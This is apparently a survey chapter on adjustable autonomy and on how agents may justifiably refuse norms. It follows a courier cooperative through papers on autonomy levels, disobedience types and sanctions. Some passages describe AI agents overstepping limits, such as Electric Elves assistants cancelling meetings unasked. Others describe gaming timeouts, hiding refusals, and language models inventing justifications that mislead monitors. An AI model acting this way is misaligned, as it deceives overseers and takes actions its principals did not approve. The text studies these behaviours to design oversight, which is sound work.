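The newcomer in *Reading the Room* keeps an explicit record of the norm it infers, but the tests by Yu and colleagues suggest that a language model may still misapply a norm it has found. A developer could therefore leave the final choice to a conventional planner. The language model would translate the cooperative's rules into conditions, duties, deadlines and sanctions, and a program like N-2APL or that of Shams and colleagues would then schedule or score the plans. This would protect the comparison of costs from the model's arithmetic errors and from persuasive but irrelevant details in the prompt. Translation errors could still affect the choice. If the model left out the exception for low batteries, a courier with 15 percent charge would factor in a penalty for breaking a duty it did not have. An inspector could find that mistake by comparing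 the translated norm with the original, which is much harder when a single prompt produces both the interpretation and the refusal.

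## Adjusting how much an agent may decide for itself

An agent can refuse a norm if its planner can weigh a penalty against a goal. Somebody still has to decide when the agent may refuse, and that decision can change. A cooperative might let its couriers decide whether to follow a norm in an ordinary week, but make that decision itself during the holiday rush. It then has to settle what changes, who changes it and what prompts the change.

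### What there is to adjust

The papers in *Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, from a 1999 symposium held by the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, deal with refineries, manufacturing cells, a space telescope and remotely driven vehicles. In such applications, autonomy mainly means how much work a machine does before a person steps in. One contributor complained that discussions of autonomy levels largely ignored the role of norms in an agent's decisions, and argued that norms can increase an agent's autonomy because an agent that knows them can predict what others will do.

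Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone distinguish several kinds of freedom that an agent can have when somebody delegates a task to it. Harko Verhagen, later a co-author of the standard definition of a normative multi-agent system, added the last item on this list:

- With executive autonomy, the agent decides only how to carry out the steps of the task. A courier might choose its speed.
- With planning autonomy, it also works out some or all of the steps, such as the route.
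- With goal autonomy, it finds goals of its own, such as an errand.
- With norm autonomy, it may violate the organisation's norms.

A designer can grant an agent norm autonomy without goal autonomy. For example, a courier whose owner sets all its goals could still be free to break the delivery norm to achieve them. A single autonomy setting would be ambiguous, because raising it could mean letting the courier choose its route or letting it choose whether to deliver at all.

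The agent can also adjust its own freedom by doing more or less than the task requires. The delegator cannot prevent this entirely, because people often delegate a task when they lack the up-to-date local knowledge to do it themselves. The cooperative's manager does not know that a bridge is closed, so the courier must be able to depart from the plan.

### Verhagen's threshold

In 2000 Verhagen proposed an autonomy threshold, a number that sets how often an agent puts its own preference before the group's. In related simulations, each agent has one model of its own preferences and another of the group's. The more alike the two models become, the more the agent has internalised the group's norms. The threshold then matters less, because the agent would choose the same action using either model.

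Researchers can easily adjust the threshold to compare populations ranging from conformist to individualist. BOID's priority order, in contrast, makes an agent favour the same side in every conflict of the same kind. Critics found the threshold too simple because agents usually deliberate about whether to obey a norm rather than leave it to chance.

The threshold controls how many deliveries the courier refuses, but not which ones. Suppose the courier would prefer to skip every delivery, and its threshold lets it do so on a random 5 percent of days. Most of the deliveries it skips would have cost it only 1 unit, and it still makes most of the 12-unit ones. A courier that refuses exactly the 12-unit deliveries also refuses on 5 percent of days, but it skips only those that cost more than they are worth to the group.

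### Controlling outside influences

*Influence-based autonomy levels in agent Decision-making* (2007) treats autonomy as a gradual property that depends on how much other agents intervene in an agent's decisions. At one extreme, an agent acts on its own observations and disregards orders and information from others, while at the other it only carries out commands.

Van der Vecht (2009), in *Adjustable Autonomy*, defines autonomy as an agent's control over what influences its beliefs and goals. An agent that follows orders can therefore be autonomous, as long as it controls whether those orders influence it. The model divides reasoning into two stages. In the influence-control stage, rules determine how observations and messages change the agent's beliefs and goals. In the decision-making stage, the agent uses the resulting beliefs and goals to choose an action.

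With Frank Dignum and John-Jules Meyer, van der Vecht tested the idea on a simulated fire brigade with one coordinator and four firefighters. The coordinator normally sees the whole world and tells each firefighter which fire to put out. The firefighters see only their surroundings. Their influence-control rules are short:

1. Believe your own observations.
2. If a superior sends a request, treat it as a command.
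3. If you have a command, select the fire it names.
4. If you have no command and see a fire, select that one.

The second rule, as printed, contains a slip that implementers would need to correct. It tests whether the content of the message is a superior, when it should test whether the sender is.

The researchers compared firefighters that follow these rules with obedient ones, which only follow orders, and disobedient ones, which ignore the coordinator. They measured the time in seconds until every fire was out:

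| Scenario | Obedient | Disobedient | Adjustable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires spread evenly | 38.7 | 36.8 | 37.0 |
| Fires spread evenly, coordinator sees half the world at a time | 93.8 | 69.8 | 70.2 |
| Fires spread unevenly | 36.8 | 66.6 | 37.1 |
| Average of the three | 56.4 | 57.7 | 48.1 |

The obedient brigade is slow when the coordinator misses fires, and the disobedient brigade is slow when the fires are far from some of the firefighters. The adjustable brigade is the fastest on average and is never more than 0.4 seconds slower than the better of these two fixed types.

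Under the third and fourth rules, a firefighter makes its own choice only when it has no order to follow. The gain therefore comes from agents filling gaps in their orders, and the result does not show that refusing orders helps. Another rule in the design would let a firefighter refuse orders, by making it ignore all messages when it perceives danger to itself, but the three scenarios involve no such danger. The firefighters also share a single goal, so none of them can gain at the brigade's expense.

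The thesis adds norms to the model by translating them into influence-control rules. The cooperative's norm could become a rule that adds the goal of delivering a stranded parcel whenever a member with at least 20 percent battery comes across one. Van der Vecht also lets the agent reason about the rules, so that it can choose its attitude to the other agents. The agents in a second firefighter simulation adjust their own autonomy this way. An agent may base its rules on how relevant a piece of information is, on what it knows about the organisation, or on how much it trusts the sender.

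Such a filter takes effect before the agent weighs any costs, so a busy agent doesn't have to consider every message it receives. But a courier whose filter ignores stranded parcels after six o'clock would never register a duty to deliver them, so its records would contain no refusals. The group can guard against this by deciding which influences a member may not block.

### Norms as the setting

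A group's norms can determine how much freedom its members have. *Flexible Autonomy and Context in Human-Agent Collectives* (Dybalova, 2017) defines autonomy as the freedom to select a course of action, and flexible autonomy as a freedom whose degree varies with the context. For example, a courier that can choose between four routes and three departure times has twelve ways to make a delivery. A norm that prescribes the route leaves three, and adding a norm that prescribes the departure time leaves one. If the route norm applies only when roads are icy, the courier loses most of its freedom when they freeze and regains it when they thaw, without anyone changing a setting.

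Dybalova built this into a working system. Software agents written in N-2APL, the scheduling language for goals and norms, receive their obligations and prohibitions from a program that represents the organisation. People in the same team are also subject to norms. A norm can apply to a whole team, which then divides it into individual duties that together fulfil it, or into smaller group norms that subgroups divide again. The organisation sets the goal and forbids certain methods, and the team decides how to reach the goal within those limits.

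Two studies tested a prototype with mixed teams of people and agents in Colored Trails, a computer game that researchers use to study how the two interact. Some teams had a human coordinator and others a software one, and the evaluation also included games with a flexible coordinator. Dybalova concluded that norms can coordinate such teams and make context-dependent autonomy possible. The work is a proof of concept aimed partly at disaster response, where a team member that oversteps its autonomy can do far more harm than in a game.

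Norms have an advantage over a numerical setting because every member can read them and know in advance how much freedom it and the others have. But the cooperative must choose between two ways of granting that freedom. It can add an exception for deliveries that would cost more than 9 units, which suits cases that the group can describe in advance. Or it can keep the duty and reduce the fine, which leaves room for cases that the group cannot foresee. With a lower fine, a courier that leaves a 12-unit parcel undelivered still commits a violation, and the cooperative can still hold it to account.

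KAoS, a framework for managing software agents, makes similar adjustments through policies, which regulate behaviour and can change while the system runs. *Toward trustworthy adjustable autonomy in KAoS* describes the aim as allowing the most useful autonomy compatible with an acceptable level of trust. Trust depends on whether people judge an agent to be competent and benevolent, and on how quickly and reliably they can bring it back into compliance when something goes wrong. A group can therefore give an agent more freedom if it can withdraw that freedom quickly. For example, a cooperative that can change a courier's policy by radio can take a risk that would be unwise if it had to wait for the courier to return to the depot.

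### Three settings for the courier

The cooperative can compare settings by their daily yield, counting 9 units for each delivery and subtracting what the delivery cost the courier. Fines make no difference to this figure, because they only move units from a member to the group. If couriers always obey, the yield is 9 − 2 = 7 units a day. If they refuse at 12, they deliver on 95 percent of days:

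0.86 × (9 − 1) + 0.09 × (9 − 6) = 7.15

If they also refuse at 6, only the first term is left.

| Setting | Yield per day |
|---|---|
| Always obey | 7.00 |
| Refuse only at 12 | 7.15 |
| Refuse at 6 and 12 | 6.88 |
| Refuse on a random 5 percent of days | 6.65 |

From the group's point of view, a courier should refuse a delivery when it would cost more than the 9 units it is worth. Some freedom to refuse therefore helps the group, but too much harms it. Letting couriers decide for themselves can have either effect. Couriers that consider the risk of expulsion refuse only when a delivery costs 12 units, and they yield 0.15 units a day more than under strict obedience. Couriers that consider only the fine also refuse when it costs 6, and they yield 0.12 units a day less than under strict obedience. If the cooperative cannot tell the two kinds apart, letting couriers decide is worthwhile only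 if more than four in nine are of the first kind.

It could instead require couriers to ask before they refuse. A manager who knows the costs would release a courier from a 12-unit delivery, saving 12 − 9 = 3 units. Asking is therefore worthwhile only if it costs less than 3 units, including the manager's time, the courier's wait and the delay to the parcel.

That calculation assumes that couriers ask only on 12-unit days. Couriers that also want to refuse on 6-unit days will ask on 14 percent of days, and on most of those days the manager will tell them to deliver. If each request costs *k* units, the yield is 7.15 − 0.14*k*, which is better than strict obedience only if *k* is below about 1.07. The cooperative can avoid the useless requests by telling its couriers not to ask about any delivery that costs less than 9 units.

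### Handing the decision to a person

Asking a person to decide is harder to organise when nobody knows how long the answer will take. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in a journal in 2002) addresses this problem. It describes the Electric Elves, a system that gave members of a research group at the University of Southern California a software assistant called Friday. Friday could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user for presentations.

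In the first version, Friday learned from its user's answers which decisions to make alone and which to hand over. After handing one over, it waited indefinitely for an answer, while the other people at the meeting waited for its user. The researchers then gave it a time limit of five minutes, after which it decided for itself. This led to serious mistakes. One Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its training examples. Another wrongly cancelled the group's weekly meeting when it ran out of time. A third postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time, and a fourth volunteered its user for a presentation the user did not want to give.

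Scerri and colleagues concluded that an agent should plan a sequence of transfers of control in advance. They write *H* for giving a decision to the human, *A* for the agent deciding, and *D* for an action that buys time, such as postponing a meeting. Under the strategy *H*(5)*A*, the agent asks the human, waits up to five minutes and then decides. Under *ADAH*, it tries to decide, postpones the deadline, tries again and finally asks the human. The value of a strategy depends on how good each party's decisions are, how likely each is to respond by a given time, and how much the team loses by waiting and by changing the schedule.

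An agent should take back a decision it has referred to a human once the expected loss from further waiting exceeds the advantage of the human's judgement over its own. If the loss per minute of waiting does not grow and the chance of an answer in the next minute stays the same, the case for waiting never weakens, so an agent that was right to ask should keep waiting.

Suppose the courier asks to be released from its 12-unit delivery, and waiting for an answer costs 0.4 units a minute. A user of the Electric Elves took about five minutes to answer at a workstation and about an hour on a handheld device. If the manager takes as long, the expected wait costs 2 units when the manager is at a desk and 24 when the manager is on the road. A release saves 3 units, so the courier should ask only when the manager is at the desk. If the parcel contains frozen food, and the cost of waiting therefore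 rises to 0.8 units a minute after ten minutes, the expected cost of waiting any longer is then 4 units, which is more than a release saves. The courier should ask, wait up to ten minutes, and deliver if it has no answer by then.

Postponement is most useful when the manager has a moderate chance of answering. The extra time is probably wasted if the manager is unlikely to answer, and the courier hardly needs it if an answer is about to arrive. Scerri and colleagues also proved that no single number of postponements is right for every situation.

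The researchers used a Markov decision process to choose between strategies. Friday then ran around the clock for months and made many thousands of decisions about its autonomy, which the paper describes as consistently sensible. When the penalty for handing over a decision rose, the program decided more for itself, as it should. The penalty for rescheduling had a less obvious effect. The program was most independent when this penalty was very low or very high, and handed over more decisions in between.

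Some users still wanted guarantees, so the researchers added safety constraints that let a user forbid Friday from taking a particular action or force it to take one. For example, a user could forbid any cancellation they had not approved. These constraints regiment the agent's choice of autonomy, and they work even if the estimates behind that choice are wrong.

The Electric Elves all worked for the success of the team, but a courier may not. Under the strategy *H*(5)*A*, a self-interested courier could send its request at three in the morning, wait five minutes for a manager who is asleep, and then decide in its own favour. The cooperative can prevent this by ruling that the duty stands if nobody answers in time, so that the courier gains nothing by asking at a bad moment. However, this rule also means that an honest courier sometimes has to make a 12-unit delivery because nobody answered.

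### Levels for language-model agents

Developers of agents built from language models have returned to the idea of levels of autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role of the user, meaning the person or AI system that made the initial request. The table applies these levels to a courier that wants to refuse a 12-unit delivery.

| Level | Role of the user | What the courier does |
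|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Points out the cost and waits for an instruction |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans the day with the user, who can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Draws up a plan that leaves the parcel and asks for the user's view |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone but asks for permission to refuse |
| 5 | Observer | Refuses, while the user can only watch |

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a simple one can run unsupervised on a simple task. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends partly on the agent's tools. A calculator program that runs all day without supervision has high autonomy and low agency. The cooperative could therefore limit a courier by making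 it ask more often or by reducing what it can do.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the scale to classify the agents that an organisation builds for itself, and calls for stricter governance at higher levels. It traces such scales back to a ten-level one that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea vehicles remotely. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) defines five levels (0 to 4) by how people and AI systems share authority along four dimensions. Separate dimensions make it easier to give an agent wide freedom in one respect and none in another.

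However, a level defines how much an agent may decide only if the scale is also given. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several scales that use the same terms differently. In one, a "consultant" is an AI that contributes when a person calls on it, while in Feng and colleagues' scale the consultant is the user, and the agent leads the work. Level 4 is the highest on the software-engineering scale, but on Feng and colleagues' scale an agent at level 4 still needs the user's approval. Two agents that report "level 4" to each other could therefore have quite different powers.

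Level 4 is also ambiguous about costs. *Defining AI Agents* says the user has to step in only when the agent meets a blocker it cannot resolve. The TrustX framework has the agent ask for approval in specified risk scenarios. A courier with a 60 percent charge can make a 12-unit delivery, so it is not blocked. It would have no reason to ask under the first description, and under the second it would ask only if somebody had listed costly norms among the risks. The complaint from 1999 still applies, because a level that describes how an agent works with its user does not settle whether the agent may break a group's norms. A level-5 courier could be programmed to obey every norm, and a level-2 courier could break one with its user's agreement.

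Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, which an independent body would issue to developers to inform others how an agent behaves. These would help a group that cannot inspect its members' programs. The cooperative could admit only couriers whose certificates show that they ask before refusing a norm. For this, the certificate would have to cover norms explicitly and lapse when the developer replaced the underlying model.

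### Who should hold the setting

An agent knows its own costs better and sooner than anyone else does. In van der Vecht's second simulation, firefighters could safely adjust their own autonomy because they had no interests apart from the brigade's. But a courier that controls its own autonomy setting can raise it on the days when obeying is costly, which makes the setting meaningless. At the least, a change the courier makes should not affect any parcel it has already encountered.

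The group loses 9 units when a parcel stays in the road, so it has good reason to control the autonomy setting. In a framework by Barber and Martin, an agent's autonomy is its share in the group's decision about a task. An agent can propose a different way of deciding, which the others can accept or reject. This prevents a member from granting itself more freedom, but it takes time, and a group that shares none of a courier's losses may be too strict. For example, a majority with new batteries could vote that nobody may ever refuse, and leave the members with old batteries to bear the losses.

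If a human controls the setting, the choice of human matters. On the definition used by Feng and colleagues, the courier's user may well be the owner who sent it out that morning. The owner benefits from the courier's refusals almost as much as the courier does, so the owner's approval gives the cooperative little protection. The person who can release a courier from a norm should answer to the group and be easy to reach, since a manager who takes an hour to reply is no use for a decision worth 3 units.

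These considerations favour dividing control among the group, the agent and a human. The group can set limits, for instance that no courier may refuse medicine or any delivery that costs it less than 9 units. Within those limits, the agent can decide for itself, because it knows its own costs and a wrong choice does little damage. A human should decide the rare cases in which a mistake would do enough harm to justify waiting for a human decision.

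The cooperative can also adjust the limits according to a courier's record. It might let a new member refuse for a trial period of 30 days and watch for refusals of deliveries that would have cost 6 units. Deliveries cost that much on 9 percent of days, and the cooperative detects half of all refusals, so it has about a 75 percent chance of catching at least one refusal by a courier that refuses on all such days. But it has to know that the delivery would have cost 6 units and not 12, and usually only the courier can report that.

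## Telling a justified refusal from a self-serving one

Suppose a courier leaves its parcel in the road and reports that the delivery would have cost it 12 units. Even if the figure is true, the cooperative must decide whether it justifies the refusal. The courier's refusal limit of about 7 units is not enough to decide this, because it leaves out the group's loss of 9 units. If the delivery would have cost 8 units, the courier had a motive to refuse but no justification, because it saved less than the group lost. A cost of 12 units would justify the refusal, because the courier saved more than the group lost. But if the parcel contained medicine worth 50 units to the group, the same cost would not be a justification.

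### Four types of disobedience

In *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Slavkovik and colleagues sort refusals by the argument the agent can offer, whether it wants others to know about the refusal, and how it regards the sanction.

| Type | Example | Publicity | Sanction | Argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct disobedience | A driverless taxi speeds on an empty road to arrive sooner | Hides the violation | Wants to avoid it | No justification |
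| Exception | A taxi speeds because its passenger has a medical emergency | Indifferent | Expects a waiver | A justification |
| Civil disobedience | Activists post banned images of breasts so that a platform will stop treating health advice as explicit content | Wants attention | Accepts it | An explanation of why the rule should change |
| Trolling | A car always speeds, to show that its owner can afford to ignore the law | Wants attention | Welcomes it | None |

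A justification gives reasons why whoever monitors and enforces the norms should not punish the agent. An excuse is a claim that obeying was outside the agent's control. An explanation only describes how the violation happened. A courier that leaves its parcel to warn traffic about an injured cyclist has a justification. A courier that fails to deliver because the recipient's gate is locked has an excuse, and one that fails to deliver because it wanted to save its battery has only an explanation.

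Slavkovik and colleagues take five kinds of excuse from earlier research: the agent lacked knowledge, lacked ability, faced a conflicting norm, interpreted the situation differently, or did what everyone else does. A courier that refused on purpose could also say that everyone does it, so the wording of an excuse is poor evidence that a violation was unintentional.

### Monitoring, classifying and responding

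The procedure that Slavkovik and colleagues propose keeps the norms separate from the policy for enforcing them. It has five steps:

1. The institution opens a case for every event it observes.
2. It works out which norms applied and whether the agent violated any of them. If information is missing or inconsistent, it amends the file and records why.
3. If the agent offers a justification, the institution checks it. If the justification passes and the policy permits a waiver, the case is an exception.
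4. The institution assigns every other violation to one type. A valid excuse makes it unintentional. Civil disobedience requires a public declaration, a valid explanation, an explicit protest and a readiness to accept the sanction. Trolling requires a public declaration, no argument, and signs such as boasting that the agent wants the sanction. Everything else is direct disobedience.
5. The institution responds according to the type. It punishes direct disobedience and reviews its monitoring. It punishes civil disobedience too, but also records the protest for a review of the norm. It punishes trolls without letting them influence that review, and it usually treats unintentional violations more leniently.

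A waiver cancels the sanction but leaves the violation on record. If the cooperative waived 50 refusals on the same hill, it could see from those records that the delivery norm needed an exception for that hill.

An agent whose claim fails the check is classed as directly disobedient. This protects the institution from unsupported claims, but it also misclassifies honest agents that have no proof. The check can also be too weak. At a minimum, an argument only has to be relevant, consistent with the agent's account, and not contradicted by reliable evidence. If nobody else measured what the delivery would have cost, the courier's claim of 12 units passes. A policy that requires positive proof would close this gap but would also reject more honest claims.

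The rule for excuses has a loophole. Suppose a courier decides to abandon its parcel and learns afterwards that the recipient's gate was locked all day. The locked gate is a relevant excuse and the evidence supports it, so the institution classifies the violation as unintentional, although the refusal was deliberate. The institution should also check when the courier learned the fact it offers as an excuse.

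Civil disobedience is harder to fake, because the agent has to announce the violation and accept the sanction. A courier expects to lose about 7 units if it hides a refusal, since the cooperative detects only half of all refusals, and about 14 if it announces one. A courier that cared only about its own costs would rather make a 12-unit delivery than openly refuse it. One that does refuse openly probably has some other reason, which the cooperative should hear.

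Slavkovik and colleagues report no experiment, arguing that a toy system with a narrow domain would have taught them no more about their design's weaknesses than conceptual analysis did. An experiment could still have measured how often reviewers classified the same case differently, which matters because a single label determines the response. The procedure also assumes that the institution does not err. Slavkovik and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it to future work to give agents a way to contest decisions.

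### A tournament of reasons

An agent that knows how the institution will classify its behaviour can take this into account before it acts. For this choice, Slavkovik and colleagues adapt a model by the philosopher Chris Tucker, in which the agent compares its options in pairs, as in a tournament. Each consideration has two weights. Its justifying weight (JW) supports choosing one option over the other, and its requiring weight (RW) counts against choosing the other. The agent adds up each kind of weight separately and applies two tests:

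- *A* is acceptable against *B* if JW(*A* over *B*) ≥ RW(*B* over *A*).
- *A* is decisive against *B* if RW(*A* over *B*) > JW(*B* over *A*).

In the example of the banned images, the comparison between openly protesting and obeying looks like this:

| Consideration | Option it supports | Justifying weight | Requiring weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public health | Protest | 3 | 2 |
| Chance of reform | Protest | 3 | 2 |
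| Openness and integrity | Protest | 2 | 1 |
| **Total for protesting** | | **8** | **5** |
| Cost of the sanction | Obey | 2 | 2 |
| Stability of norms | Obey | 2 | 1 |
| **Total for obeying** | | **4** | **3** |

Protesting is acceptable because 8 is at least 3, and decisive because 5 is more than 4. It also beats posting the images secretly, by 6 to 4 on the first test and 4 to 3 on the second, so the agent protests.

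A one-point change on an invented scale can make the protest optional instead of required. If the justifying weight of the sanction's cost rises from 2 to 3, the total for obeying becomes 5, which is just enough to make obeying acceptable too. Protesting is then no longer decisive, and the agent has to choose between the two options by a third weight, for how commendable each one is. The example gives no values for this weight, and Slavkovik and colleagues do not explain how an agent should set its weights.

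Even so, having two weights helps with costs because it separates what an agent may refuse from what it should refuse. Suppose a cost to the courier itself supports refusing but does not count against delivering, since the courier wrongs nobody by bearing it. Its justifying weight is the size of the cost, and its requiring weight is zero. Both weights are 9 for the delivery's worth to the group. If the cost is 12 units, the courier may either refuse (12 ≥ 9) or deliver (9 ≥ 0). If the cost is 6 units, the courier should deliver, because the cost is too small to justify refusing (6 < 9). If delivering would leave an injured cyclist in danger, that harm counts heavily against delivering, and the courier should refuse.

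The tournament determines only what the agent has most reason to do given its own weights, and the cooperative does not have to accept those weights.

### The robot and the third beer

A house robot that drives to its charging station instead of fetching a third beer refuses because obeying has a cost, yet Slavkovik and colleagues class this as direct disobedience. In their account, such an agent either expects that the violation will probably go unnoticed, since the owner may be too drunk to notice, or finds it worth the sanction.

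They also judge the refusal unjustifiable by the philosopher Bernard Gert's standard. Under that standard, a violation is strongly justifiable if all impartial agents would publicly allow it, weakly justifiable if only some would, and unjustifiable if none would. Their judgment seems harsh, because some impartial people would surely let a robot charge its battery before serving a third beer.

The example combines a cost with concealment, but the robot could face the same cost without concealing anything. It could announce that its battery is at 8 percent and that it will bring the beer in 20 minutes, so it would no longer depend on its owner's drunkenness. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik and colleagues require a machine to give reasons with every refusal, and they list the refusals that a user may override. If a machine refuses in order to protect itself or to work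 efficiently, the user may override it only in an emergency. A third beer is not an emergency, so the announced refusal would stand. That result fits poorly with the paper's suggestion that a machine should put human goals ahead of efficiency.

Being open about a refusal is not enough to make it a justified exception to the norm, because a robot could announce its reasons every time and still never fetch anything. The cost of complying must also meet some conditions.

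### What turns a cost into a justification

Singh and Singh (2023), in *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems*, argue that the legitimacy of a refusal should determine the sanction, and that a small sanction does not show that a refusal is legitimate. They draw three tests from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas and illustrate them with court cases. For the robot, the objective test is whether the battery was in fact low. The subjective test is whether the robot believed this and acted on it. The practical test is whether charging was the right thing to do in the circumstances.

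The size of the cost matters most when it is extreme. In *Ploof v. Putnam* (1908), a man caught in a storm tied his boat to a stranger's dock. The owner's employee untied it, the boat was destroyed and the man's family was injured. The Vermont Supreme Court held that necessity justified using the dock. A robot has no comparable justification for refusing a norm if obeying it would only mean charging for longer tomorrow.

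The kind of cost also matters. Singh and Singh consider a banker who breaks the rules for approving loans. A larger year-end bonus is not a valid reason, but serving a client's interest can be. The courier's 12 units could stand for lost earnings, or for a battery so drained that the courier would stop in the middle of a busy road. The group has more reason to excuse a refusal if the courier would otherwise stop in traffic than if it would only lose earnings.

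*Norms and Value Based Reasoning* (Bench-Capon and Modgil, 2017) helps with the question of who would be worse off if the agent complied. Its agents choose between actions by ranking the values that each action promotes or harms, such as life, safety and pleasure. Bench-Capon and Modgil hold that it is not moral to prefer a minor value for oneself to an important value for somebody else. If the robot saves its battery for its own convenience, it puts itself ahead of its owner. If it needs the battery to remind the owner to take heart medicine at midnight, running out of power would harm the owner, so the refusal protects something more important than a beer.

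Bench-Capon and Modgil rank values but compare only the most important one at stake, and they leave the degree of harm to future work. Their method therefore ignores how much an agent would lose by complying, as BOID's priority order does. It can identify the kinds of reason that justify a refusal, but the group still needs numbers to decide how large the loss must be.

An agent should also consider whether obeying would still serve the norm's purpose. British drivers must keep to the left for safety and progress. When a parked car blocks the lane, Bench-Capon and Modgil have the driver compare the possible combinations of its own actions and an oncoming car's. If a car is coming, most drivers should wait. If the road is clear, crossing to the right allows progress without endangering anybody, and is a better way to break the rule than mounting the pavement. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*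 (Mirsky, 2025) similarly has the agent consider the plan behind an instruction as well as the instruction itself.

Singh and Singh go further and argue that an agent can have a duty to break a norm when obeying would lead to a bad outcome. They limit this duty to harm that the agent can foresee and that follows closely from obeying. So a courier cannot refuse every delivery just because it might one day need its battery to help in an accident.

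Even a serious cost does not justify refusal if the agent had a better alternative. In an example from *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a taxi may stop on the road to let customers in and out, but the law-enforcement side of the debate removes this exception if a parking spot was nearby. The courier should likewise check whether a colleague could take the parcel.

A refusal is also harder to justify if the agent helped create the cost. In a fable that Bench-Capon and Modgil adapt, an ant promises to feed a grasshopper in return for summer songs, and then the harvest fails. They think the ant could justify either keeping the promise or saving its own life, but they call the agreement foolhardy because both parties could have foreseen a bad harvest. A courier that joined the cooperative knowing about the 12-unit days has a weaker case for refusing than one that meets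 an unexpected flood, and its case is weaker still if it forgot to charge its battery overnight.

### Keeping benefit apart from legitimacy

*PAVE* (Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) builds some of these conditions into agents that run on language models. An agent scores the benefit and the legitimacy of breaking a rule separately. The legitimacy score depends on whether obeying would cause real harm, whether the violation is as small as possible, and whether a lawful action would achieve the same result. If this score is below a threshold, the agent must obey, however large the benefit.

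In a simulated town, two agents were 15 minutes late for an important meeting and saw others cross against a red light. Being late gave them a motive to jaywalk, but it failed the tests for legitimacy. With GPT-4o and the threshold in place, the agents jaywalked in 4 percent of their opportunities. When Yehia and colleagues removed the threshold, the agents jaywalked in 39 percent, although they still calculated the legitimacy score. The threshold still allowed agents to break rules in an emergency: during a fire, they broke traffic rules in 81 percent of opportunities to escape. They broke unrelated rules in only 2 percent, compared with 21 percent without the threshold.

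This is good evidence that an agent should not include legitimacy in a single sum of costs and benefits. But the scenarios were clear-cut, the models were older, and each agent derived its threshold from its own personality, so a cautious agent had a higher threshold than a reckless one. A cooperative that wanted equal treatment would have to set the threshold itself.

### Justifications that agents invent

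Any system that waives sanctions for good reasons rewards agents for producing them. *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* reports three experiments, with 3,596 participants, in which people disapproved less of robots that justified breaking a norm than of robots that merely explained it, even when they disagreed with what the robot had done. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, found that language models whose training conflicts with their instructions can produce plausible justifications for violating those instructions. A monitor that flagged a violation when given only the final answer could approve it when also given the reasoning.

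The robot with the low battery could claim that it refused the third beer to protect its owner's health. The owner had already drunk two beers, and concern for health is a respectable reason. The claim might pass the objective and practical tests even though the robot never considered health.

Independent evidence limits invented costs. Suppose couriers refuse on every 6-unit and every 12-unit day and always report a cost of 12. Only 5 in every 14 reports, or 36 percent, are true. If the cooperative compares the reports with the charge that other couriers used on the same route, it might expose 80 percent of the false ones and wrongly reject 10 percent of the true ones, so 71 percent of the reports that pass would be true. One honest courier in ten would still face a fine, so agents need a way to contest the decision. Costs such as a missed errand are harder to check, and the cooperative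 could reasonably give them less weight.

Logs help to establish what the agent knew and when. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) calls for a tamper-evident record of each agent's actions, their timing and their effects. If the robot has to log its reason before it turns towards the charging station, it cannot substitute a better one later, though it can still log a false one. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, also point out that an agent may have to decide what information to store. The group should therefore specify what a log must contain, so that an agent cannot keep only the entries that help its case.

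A reviewer can also question the agent. Cranefield and Oren describe accountability as a process in which an agent gives an account, the two sides debate it, and the reviewer reaches a judgment. In their earthquake scenario, a robot delivers supplies late and tells the operator that another robot blocked the direct route. The operator asks the second robot, which confirms that it was on an urgent rescue. The operator asks why the first robot did not request a new aerial map, and learns that a norm prevented this because the existing map was only two hours old. The operator changes the norm instead of punishing the robot.

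Howe and Carroll's findings suggest that a reviewer should judge the act from the evidence before reading the agent's argument. The reviewer can also compare cases. If a courier's claim that high costs force it to refuse is true, it should refuse about as often on watched streets as on unwatched ones where deliveries cost the same.

None of this shows for certain why an agent refused. The motive may not matter much when the cooperative is deciding on a single fine. If a courier leaves a 12-unit parcel only because nobody is watching, the refusal still saves more than the group loses, and the cooperative could waive the fine on those grounds. The motive matters more when the cooperative decides how much freedom to give the courier next, because the same courier may well leave a 6-unit parcel tomorrow.

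## How fines, expulsion and prevention change what agents do

The cooperative wants a courier to leave its parcel undelivered only when delivering it would cost more than the 9 units the delivery is worth. The cooperative often cannot check what a delivery would have cost, but it can choose sanctions that lead even a purely self-interested courier to make the choice the group wants.

### How large a fine should be

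The economist Gary Becker set out the standard theory of deterrence in 1968. In it, a fine should equal the harm a violation does divided by the probability of detecting the violation. The expected fine then equals the harm, so a self-interested agent refuses to obey only when obeying would cost it more than the harm its violation would do.

A refusal costs the cooperative 9 units, and the cooperative detects half of all refusals, so the fine should be 9 ÷ ½ = 18 units. The table compares this fine with the existing one and a higher one, ignoring expulsion. The yield is the value of the deliveries minus their cost to the courier.

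| Fine | Refusal limit | Deliveries the courier refuses | Yield per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 units | 4 | Those that cost 6 or 12 | 6.88 |
| 18 units | 9 | Those that cost 12 | 7.15 |
| 30 units | 15 | None | 7.00 |

Under the 8-unit fine, the courier leaves parcels that it could have delivered for 6 units. Under the 30-unit fine, it spends 12 units on a delivery worth 9. Perfect obedience can therefore be a sign that the fine is too high.

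No delivery in the example costs between 6 and 12 units, so any fine between 12 and 24 would work as well as 18. This margin may not cover a mistake about the detection rate. If the cooperative caught only a quarter of refusals, an 18-unit fine would give a limit of 4.5, and couriers would again refuse the 6-unit parcels.

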